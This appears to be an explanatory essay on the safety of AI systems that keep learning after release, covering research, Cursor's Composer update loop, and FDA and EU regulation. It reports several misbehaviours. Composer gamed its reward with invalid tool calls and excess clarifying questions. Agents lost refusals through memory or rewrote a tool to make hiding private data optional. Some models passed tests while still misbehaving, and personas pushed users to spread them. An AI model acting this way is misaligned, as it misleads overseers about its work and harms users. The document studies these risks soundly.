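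The same experiments suggest that prevention works better than repair. Blocking a particular pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some remedies only hid the problem, so models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The paper's own tests of eight models and 13 training datasets found that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. One might deceive people while another gave dangerous advice, so a developer who repairs a model needs to test for more than the fault it first noticed.

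Harmless training data can also weaken safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on four ordinary tasks in turn: following instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Training on tasks in sequence is closer to continual learning than a single round of fine-tuning is, although each stage still used a fixed dataset.

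Bach and colleagues suspected that a few examples caused most of the damage. For each example, they measured the size of its gradient, which shows how much training on it would change the weights. Many examples with large gradients had a one-word target answer where the model would normally have written a paragraph. Training on them moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. The researchers therefore set aside the examples with unusually high or low error, and trained only on those whose gradients were closest to the median, about a fifth of each batch. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

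| Model | All examples | Random selection | Moderate gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The results varied widely from stage to stage, and even the filtered models were less safe than before fine-tuning, when the success rate was about 2% for the first model and 3% for the second. But this filter could suit a model that learns in use, because nobody has to recognise harmful content in a stream of data too large to read. It requires about 51% more computation.

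Bach and colleagues build on earlier evidence that a model's safety holds within a certain region of possible weights and collapses abruptly at the edge. A model that learns in use could therefore keep passing tests while its weights drifted towards that edge. A limit on drift would have to stop the model well short of the edge, but nobody knows in advance where the edge is.

Other models get worse gradually. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that set their own coding tasks and trained on their attempts to solve them. This is closer to continual learning than ordinary fine-tuning is. They tested two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, and safety declined throughout. Regularly comparing the model with the original would catch this kind of drift. In a separate experiment, an agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped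 refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

### Testing many diverging copies

Regular testing is manageable for one model, but a company might give every customer a copy that learns separately. Detecting a rise in a failure rate from 1% to 1.2% takes 42,600 answers per version, so testing 100,000 copies would take more than four billion answers. The copies would have changed again by the time the company finished.

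Testing a sample of the copies gives a good estimate of their average behaviour but can miss the worst ones. If one copy in 10,000 has gone badly wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no bad copies. A company can avoid this problem by using everyone's feedback to update a single shared model, as Cursor does, but the model then can't learn separately for each customer.

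Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a system's trajectory, meaning the path it may take as it learns, instead of a single snapshot.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour.

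The results would also provide training data for a monitor that takes a deployed copy's current state z(s, t) and its likely next inputs, and forecasts the copy's abilities and tendencies some number of turns later. The monitor could learn to do this from the simulated histories, without an explanation of how the state produces the behaviour. If the forecasts were reliable, a company could test the few copies that seemed likely to cause harm and pause their learning before they did.

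Reliable forecasts may be impossible for some systems. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · exp(λt),

where δ(t) is the difference at time t and λ is a positive rate. Suppose that differences between copies double every week. Measuring a copy's state 1,000 times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about 10 weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

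A system may also have several patterns of behaviour that tend to persist once a copy falls into them. Every simulated copy might settle into a harmless pattern even if an unusual series of real conversations could lead to a dangerous one. No number of good trajectories can therefore rule out danger, although a single bad one proves that it exists.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule F, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same input:

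d(F(z), F(z′)) ≤ k · d(z, z′), with k < 1,

where d is the distance between the states z and z′. Small early differences then fade, which makes forecasting easier. However, the effects of old lessons fade in the same way, so a system that is very predictable may not remember much of what its user taught it.

Trajectory-based evaluation is still mostly a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend trying it now on systems that learn through context and memory. That would show how serious these obstacles are before weight updates become common.

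### Tracing and undoing small updates

A fault can be easier to trace in a model that learns in use than in a new version. If the model changes in small steps and the developer saves a copy after each one, searching the copies can narrow down when the fault began. By contrast, OpenAI combined several changes in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which made the cause hard to isolate.

Suppose a fault appears after one of 1,000 updates and then stays. The developer can test the copy saved halfway through, rule out half of the updates, and repeat, finding the update responsible in about 10 rounds. If the fault built up over hundreds of small changes, no single update is responsible, and each change may be too small to measure.

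Finding the update may still leave the example that caused it unknown, since attribution methods could not reliably identify such examples in Nautiyal's experiments. Knowing when a fault began is enough for a rollback, but rolling back also removes everything useful the model has learned since then, which for a personal assistant could be months of a user's corrections.

The best experimental evidence on tracing drift comes from agents that rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools while their weights stay fixed. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave such agents access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. They compared each agent with a copy that did the same tasks but could not update itself. An update that made the agent more thorough on one task might lead it to reveal private details on another.

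The updating agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, while the twins failed none. The safety comparison exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had searched for tests that an updating agent would fail and its twin would pass. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the updating agents failed 32% and the twins 24%, so learning made the agents less safe, but most of their failures might have happened without it.

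Without the twins, a developer could easily have blamed the updates for every failure. A company could run a twin beside a deployed agent as a fixed reference while the agent keeps changing. The comparison would show only that learning as a whole caused a problem. Das and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the problem to one update would require a second agent that differed only in that update.

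Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. On Kimi K2.5, one of the models, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe cases. The monitor is the only method in the study that could prevent harm from an update nobody had noticed. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. One agent had rewritten a tool so that hiding sensitive details became optional, and a fault like that may never appear in the agent's reasoning.

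### Memories that people can read

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by letting the system learn through written notes instead of changes to its weights. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* names readable memory and the ability to undo updates as the two properties that matter most for safety. Coding agents that keep notes in text files already come close to having both, since a person can open a file and delete a bad lesson.

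A system can learn a lot from written notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a frozen model on 97 simulated banking tasks, each repeated four times. After each attempt, the model wrote a short rule for that situation. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of a model without memory. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the model without memory. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and were testing the company's own memory system. They measured usefulness, not safety.

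Readable notes can still cause harm that no reader would spot. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only. All seven then became more likely to carry out harmful instructions on all three safety tests. On one web-browsing test, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

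The notes were mostly about how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act when they should have refused. In a related experiment, memories raised GPT-4o's rate from 37% to 51%, but extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%, so the longer prompts were not the cause. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. The effect appeared early, and no model returned to its original level of safety as it gathered more experience.

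Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent. After it built up notes on strategy over three rounds of work, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In other tests, agents learned misleading shortcuts from memories of past successes. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds nobody had asked for because earlier refunds had earned good ratings.

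Deleting one note would not have solved these problems, because no single note was bad. But the weights had not changed, so a developer could restore the original behaviour by removing the whole memory. That makes correction much more certain than for a model whose weights have changed, even when the cause is no easier to find. A milder remedy is to add memories of refusing harmful tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced the damage but also made agents refuse some harmless requests.

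Memories can also outlast the model that wrote them. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, its success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher than with no memory. Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's notes. A bad habit could pass to the next version in the same way, without any training, so a release review should test the new model with the memories it will inherit.

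### The case for learning after deployment

Some researchers think freezing a model is the riskier choice. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system should keep learning if its environment is too complex to master in training and it still receives reliable feedback. The system's own actions change its environment, outside conditions shift, its owners' goals evolve, and unforeseen events occur. A fixed system then either gets worse or has to wait for people to retrain it, and the researchers think both carry safety risks.

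A model can become less safe even if its weights don't change. A chatbot that recognised every common scam in January may miss a new one in June, and rerunning January's tests would not reveal the problem. Learning in use could also let a developer train away a newly discovered fault at once instead of waiting for the next release.

Their best example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that learns from live results how to match drivers with passengers. The system raised revenue by more than $30 million a year and shortened pickup times. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the full launch they repeatedly switched between the old and new systems to measure the difference. Behdin and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a learning system after release and have a fallback in case it goes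 wrong.

Their argument works only if the feedback measures what the developer cares about. Lyft can quickly learn whether a passenger got a ride. CodeBot's developer can learn just as quickly whether a user was happy with an answer, but may never learn whether the user was a security researcher or a criminal.

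## Frequent updates with a test before each one

Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor, edits files and runs commands for programmers. It learns from its users much like the imaginary CodeBot, but Cursor tests each new set of weights before anyone uses it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method, which Cursor first tried on its smaller Tab model. Cursor can now release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

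Composer's weights are fixed while people use each version, so Cursor releases versions like any other developer. But each version is trained on what users did with the previous one a few hours earlier, so to a regular user the product seems to learn as they use it. Versions and continual learning are therefore two ends of a range, with a company that replaces its model once a year near one end and CodeBot at the other. At its fastest rate, Cursor would release about 1,750 versions of Composer a year.

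### How Cursor updates Composer

Developers train most coding models in simulated environments. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer, so the model is less prepared for real work than its training scores suggest. Cursor avoids this problem by also training on real sessions.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Cursor records how users respond and turns those responses into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. The new version might still be worse in some unexpected way, so Cursor runs it through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the results show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

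Frequent updates have a technical advantage because this kind of training works best on answers from the model being trained. If Cursor waited a month, it would be adjusting the latest model based on people's reactions to an older one. Jackson and colleagues say this would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A longer gap between updates is therefore not automatically safer.

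In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter. Kept edits are probably a better measure of quality than thumbs-up ratings, but people also keep code with security flaws they haven't noticed.

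### How Composer gamed its reward

A model games its reward when it scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Composer did this in at least two ways.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

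Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how many Composer asked. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

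A simple reward with invented numbers shows why both tricks worked. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Asking a question therefore scores better than editing whenever p is below one half. A discarded tool call also scores 0, so the model can use one to avoid the risk of a wrong edit in the same way. If the developer subtracts a small penalty c for each question, editing scores better than asking whenever p is above (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.4, the model should edit whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right. Too large a penalty would make it edit when it ought to ask.

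Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will notice the trick, which in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for the two tricks Cursor found, since both left people without the code they had asked for, but less so for behaviour that people like, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A coding model that praised a poor design, or deleted a failing test so that a program seemed to work, might also please its users until something broke.

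### What a five-hour cycle can test

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so testing gets only part of that time. Automated tests of coding skill fit easily. A developer could also test the model on several hundred harmful requests, or on questions designed to reveal flattery, and have another model score the answers. CursorBench is the only test that Jackson and colleagues name.

There isn't time for experts to spend days with each version, or for outsiders to try to make it misbehave. Some faults also take longer than five hours to become obvious in use. OpenAI needed about three days to see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Cursor could release 14 more versions of Composer in that time, and more than 500 in the four months it took OpenAI to trace the goblins.

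Small changes also add up quickly at this pace. If every update made Composer 0.2% less likely to edit, no ordinary test would detect the change from a single update, but after 30 days and 144 updates the editing rate would have fallen by a quarter. A chart of the rate over several weeks would make the decline obvious.

Testing this often also causes problems. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates would raise nearly 90 false alarms a year at Cursor's fastest rate, and staff might start to ignore them. A more lenient test would raise fewer but let more real faults through. If the questions never change, the company will also tend to release versions that happen to do well on those questions, so the scores will gradually become a poorer measure of how well the model does on other tasks.

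Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, and users to check in only every few hours or less often. Their feedback should be more informative because they will be judging a finished result, but some of it would arrive after Cursor had replaced the version that did the work. The company is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would give it several diverging models to test instead of one.

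### Judging an update against the deployed model

A developer's judgment of an update can depend on which older version they compare it with. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a benchmark for driving software. The team studied two planners, programs that choose a car's path from the positions of nearby vehicles and people. They treated one version of each planner as the deployed model, then updated it on seven groups of real driving records, one group at a time. No cars were learning on the road, and the team had trained the "deployed" version of one planner, PlanTF, themselves.

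Each version drove through 20-second scenes in a simulator, which scored its driving. In one run, the deployed PlanTF scored 0.528. The score was 0.198 after six updates and 0.378 after the seventh. A reviewer who compared the seventh update only with the sixth would see a large improvement and approve it, even though it was clearly worse than the deployed model.

Researchers who study continual learning often use another reference. They take the model's score on each group of data just after it has learned that group, and measure how much the score changes by the end. The average change is called backward transfer, and a negative value means that the model has forgotten some of what it learned. Li and colleagues relate it to the total change since deployment:

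total change = change up to learning + (6/7) × backward transfer.

The first term on the right is the average difference between the deployed model's score on a group and the score just after learning that group. The factor of 6/7 appears because no group follows the seventh, so the model has no chance to forget it. Across 12 PlanTF runs, backward transfer was −0.007, indistinguishable from zero, but the total change was −0.135, so nearly all the loss had happened before the usual measurement of forgetting began.

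The kind of test mattered as much as the reference. A simpler method, called open-loop testing, compares the planner's intended path with a human driver's, without letting the planner drive. By this measure, the final PlanTF model beat the deployed one in six of the 12 runs. In the simulator, it scored worse in all 12, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A company that relied on open-loop testing would have released six updates that probably made the driving worse.

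Here too, an average hid many individual changes. On groups that PlanTF had already learned, later updates made it fail 116 scenes it had passed and pass 117 it had failed. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because two models trained the same way with different random numbers also disagreed on some scenes.

Whether a test finds a fault can depend on when it is run. Training on the "stationary" group of records badly damaged the other planner, Diffusion Planner, when the team trained only small modules added to the frozen model. The driving score fell from about 0.79 to 0.32 when this group came last. When it came earlier, the next update repaired most of the damage, so a test at the end would not have revealed it. In a loop like Cursor's, people would have used the damaged version until that update. Mixing in stored examples from earlier groups prevented the collapse, except when the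 harmful group came first and nothing had been stored yet.

Small tests also missed declines in performance. On 56 scenes, Diffusion Planner with stored examples showed no detectable change from the deployed model. On 630 scenes, it scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 for the deployed model. The smaller test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 or more.

None of the four main update methods measurably improved on the deployed model in the simulator. The training recipe may be part of the reason, since training on all seven groups together also failed to beat the deployed model's driving score. The result therefore doesn't mean that updates usually do harm.

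Li and colleagues used the original deployed model as their reference for all seven updates. If a company releases every approved update and compares each candidate only with the model in service, its reference is the previous update rather than the original model.

### Change plans for medical AI

Medical regulators faced this problem before chatbots became popular. Babic, Gerke and colleagues called it the "update problem" in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Science, 2019). A regulator can approve only the version it has examined, which prevents the software from learning from new patients, or it can let the software keep changing, which means doctors may rely on a version no regulator has seen. The paper urged regulators to put more weight on continuous monitoring of risk.

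That April, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed an intermediate option, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again each time. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

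For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test scans and the score the new version has to reach. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version, says that test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites. The maker has to set the passing score in advance so that it can't lower it after a disappointing result.

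The 2024 version covered both changes that people make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The same kind of plan could therefore apply anywhere between occasional versions and constant learning.

A plan can still allow a gradual decline if it compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose the stroke program finds 95% of strokes, and the plan accepts any update that is up to 1 percentage point worse. Ten approved updates could reduce the rate to 85%, tripling the number of missed strokes. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. A plan that required every version to find at least 94% would prevent it.

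In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers to explain how each modification would affect the others and what all of them would do together, according to the law firm Sidley (2023). Brown and Szewczyk report that the 2025 version also calls for assessing the risks individually and cumulatively.

US law contains another safeguard. Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, according to Innolitics. A competitor therefore can't use a device with several years of planned changes as its starting point. Changes can still accumulate, because each newly cleared device can become the comparison for the next.

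Change plans suit narrow devices whose makers can list the likely changes and measure the results. Writing one for a general chatbot would be much harder, because its maker would struggle to list unexpected changes in advance, such as OpenAI's models mentioning goblins more often. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

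### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification" to the system.

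*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification legally counts as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them beforehand.

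In most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The company that wants to change its system therefore decides which changes to plan for and whether they are acceptable. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment.

One of CERRE's examples is a hiring program that a company regularly retrains on the last 12 months of applications. Each round might slightly change how well the program works for different demographic groups. If the provider's plan says only that it will retrain the program on recent applications, many rounds could add up to serious discrimination without any single change looking substantial. CERRE reads the exemption in Article 43 as requiring learned changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. That would prevent the problem if the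 provider had set a limit on the total change, but the article gives no method for setting one.

Planned changes can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital program that estimates patients' risk before surgery. Its maker retrains it as planned on newer data, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a separate program uses the risk scores to set how readily it sounds an alarm after surgery, and its maker tested it with the old scores. The alarm program might now miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't changed and the update to the risk program followed an approved plan.

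These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the exemption for planned changes but delayed most of the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether many small updates can together count as a significant change, so a hiring program that learned a little every month might stay exempt long after it had stopped behaving like the original.

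General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. CERRE notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no official baseline for judging a modification. The rules on substantial modification probably would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update and probably don't cover Composer.

### Why the interval matters less than the test

The time between updates explains few of these failures. CodeBot's changes go into use without a test. GPT-4o went through several tests, but none measured flattery, and waiting another month would not have changed that. The hiring program could pass a sensible test after every round of retraining and still end up far from the system its provider first assessed.

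A developer can guard against gradual decline by setting two limits for each important trait. The first would cap how much worse an update may be than the version before it, and the second would cap how much worse any version may be than a fixed original. With limits of 1 and 3 percentage points, the stroke program could never fall below 92%, whether its maker updated it every year or every five hours. If the program reached the second limit, its maker would have to stop and either repair it or justify a new baseline in a full review. More frequent updates would only bring that review sooner.

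## Influence through people and text that no single release review covers

A developer can store the original version of a model indefinitely, but if using the model changes the people who judged that version, they may judge later versions by a different standard.

Suppose a chatbot is slightly too warm. Its users come to expect this, and their text and ratings help to train a warmer successor. The testers, who use chatbots all day, find the new model's tone ordinary, and an A/B test correctly shows that users like it. After several releases like this, the model is far from what people wanted before they used it, even though nobody made a mistake at any one release.

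This influence occurs only if the model changes people, the change reaches the developer's data or tests, and the developer trains on it without noticing. The evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the other two.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and its later data seem to confirm the prediction.

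A simplified version of the mathematics applies to the warm chatbot. Suppose that people who have never used a chatbot prefer a warmth of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that using one raises their preferred level by half of the chatbot's own warmth. The developer measures this preference perfectly and matches it in the next version:

wₜ₊₁ = 20 + 0.5 wₜ,

where wₜ is the warmth of version t. If the first version has a warmth of 20, the next three have 30, 35 and 37.5, and later versions approach 40. At 40, people prefer exactly what they are getting, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In general it settles at μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the original preference and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With an ε of 0.75, the warmth would settle at 80.

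Every version in this example fits the latest ratings as well as possible, so only someone who knew the original preference could tell that the chatbot had become twice as warm as people first wanted.

The developer in the example isn't trying to change anyone's taste. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a learning system might come to exploit such changes. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. If a chatbot is scored on how well it satisfies its users, it can raise its score by giving them more of what they like or by changing what they like to something easier to provide.

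The team built a simple test in which a system predicts two numbers. The best prediction for both is zero, but a bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict on the next turn. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The team then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this selection added, learners often sacrificed accuracy now for an easier task later. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The team assumed that showing people a story increases their interest in its topic, so the simulation can't show how easily real readers' interests change.

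A company that tries several candidate models on its users for weeks and keeps the one they return to most is also selecting on long-term results. It could therefore favour a model that changes its users, even if the model's training didn't reward that. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares far fewer candidates and does so far less often.

### How chatbots change the way people talk

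Chatbots' influence on people is easiest to look for in word choice, because researchers know which words chatbots overuse. Written text is poor evidence because a chatbot may have produced it, so two research groups studied unscripted speech.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words. On a weighted average, 20 words that chatbots favour became about 23% more common, while their synonyms hardly changed. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" became less common, and the rise in "delve" could have been due to chance. The comparison can't separate ChatGPT's influence from a trend that was already under way.

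Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues addressed that problem in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since revised), using about 737,000 hours of podcast conversation. To estimate how common each word would have become without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the team repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date, they found no similar rise.

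They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that quietly preferred certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasted longer.

This is good evidence that a model can change how people talk, but the fashion for "delve" also shows that such an influence can fade instead of growing from one model to the next. Use of the word peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. The fall coincided with the free release of GPT-4o and with growing awareness that the word was a sign of AI writing. GPT-5 also has a much weaker preference for "delve" than the early GPT models had,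 so in the best-documented case of a model influencing human speech, the later model did not exaggerate the habit.

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than estimated. Few people joke about those words, so speakers may have had less reason to drop them. If the same applies to other traits, people will correct the influences they notice and keep the rest.

### How far chatbots change opinions

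A change in people's vocabulary is harmless compared with a change in their beliefs. In the experiments described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), people discussed British policy questions with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli also argues that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside experiments, even though every political campaign can use the technology.

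Eight days after that essay, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported an experiment much closer to everyday use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

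Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion, Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

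The result is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots are changing their users' politics unnoticed, but weaker evidence about tone and standards. The participants already had a view on the policy, whereas few people have a settled view on how warm an answer should be. The policy also came up only occasionally, while a chatbot's manner is present in every answer. Nobody knows whether small shifts add up over years of use or fade between conversations.

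Even when a model changes a belief, the change may not reach the text that developers collect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. The AI's arguments against the theory greatly improved these posts, but its arguments for the theory had little effect on them. A later correction also reversed the false beliefs.

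Ratings reach the developer more directly, and the same experiment is less reassuring about them. People whose AI argued for the conspiracy theory found it more informative and collaborative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than people whose AI argued against it. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the model that misled its users.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a loop of this kind could leave a whole population confidently wrong. Many people are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, each with some evidence of their own. They tell a chatbot what they think, its developer trains it on their views, and it gives the combined view back to everyone. Each person treats the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly consists of their own opinion. They become more confident and tell the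 chatbot so, and the same evidence is counted again in the next round.

Suppose N − 1 people use one chatbot. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's. One trip around the loop multiplies the confidence already in it by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this number is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so later evidence can never correct an early error. If it is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in.

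Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is harder to meet in a large population than the formula implies, because people give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They also acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out fact-checking and anything a model learns from sources other than its users.

They looked for signs of the loop in WildChat's roughly 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from 167,000 users. If each new version reinforced common ideas, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages should become less varied after a switch to that version. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches the team could examine.

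Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, these concepts became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. For the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might also change what people ask about because it is better at different tasks, without any loop through the training data.

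In a separate simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opposing views taken from Reddit, and consulted another copy that had been given everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the views converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop is possible among language models, but they may be much more suggestible than the people they played.

There is even less evidence about test standards. The sycophantic GPT-4o did well in its A/B test, but that shows only that users liked flattery, and they may have liked it just as much before they used chatbots. Roe and colleagues give drifting preferences as a reason to study repeated preference training, but their experiments used no human raters.

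### Personas and values that spread

Some people spread a model's behaviour on purpose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's description of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots take on. These personas tend to persuade users to call them up in new chats, share prompts that let other people do the same, and post descriptions of them online. Developers may later collect those posts as training data.

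One of Roe and colleagues' example answers for their "bliss" trait closely resembles such a persona, with talk of a Spiral and a Flame. That trait seldom grew in their chains of models, and such posts would be a tiny share of the text on the real web. A future model might learn to imitate the persona on request without adopting it by default.

The same LessWrong post summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some values are more likely to spread than others. A model that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later models, but a model that likes the word "delve" has no reason to promote it. In the known cases of language models trying to influence other models' training data, the models were playing a character that valued its own survival or replication. Mallen also argues that most values that motivate a model to spread them are dangerous, so those that do so most strongly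 would be among the worst to inherit.

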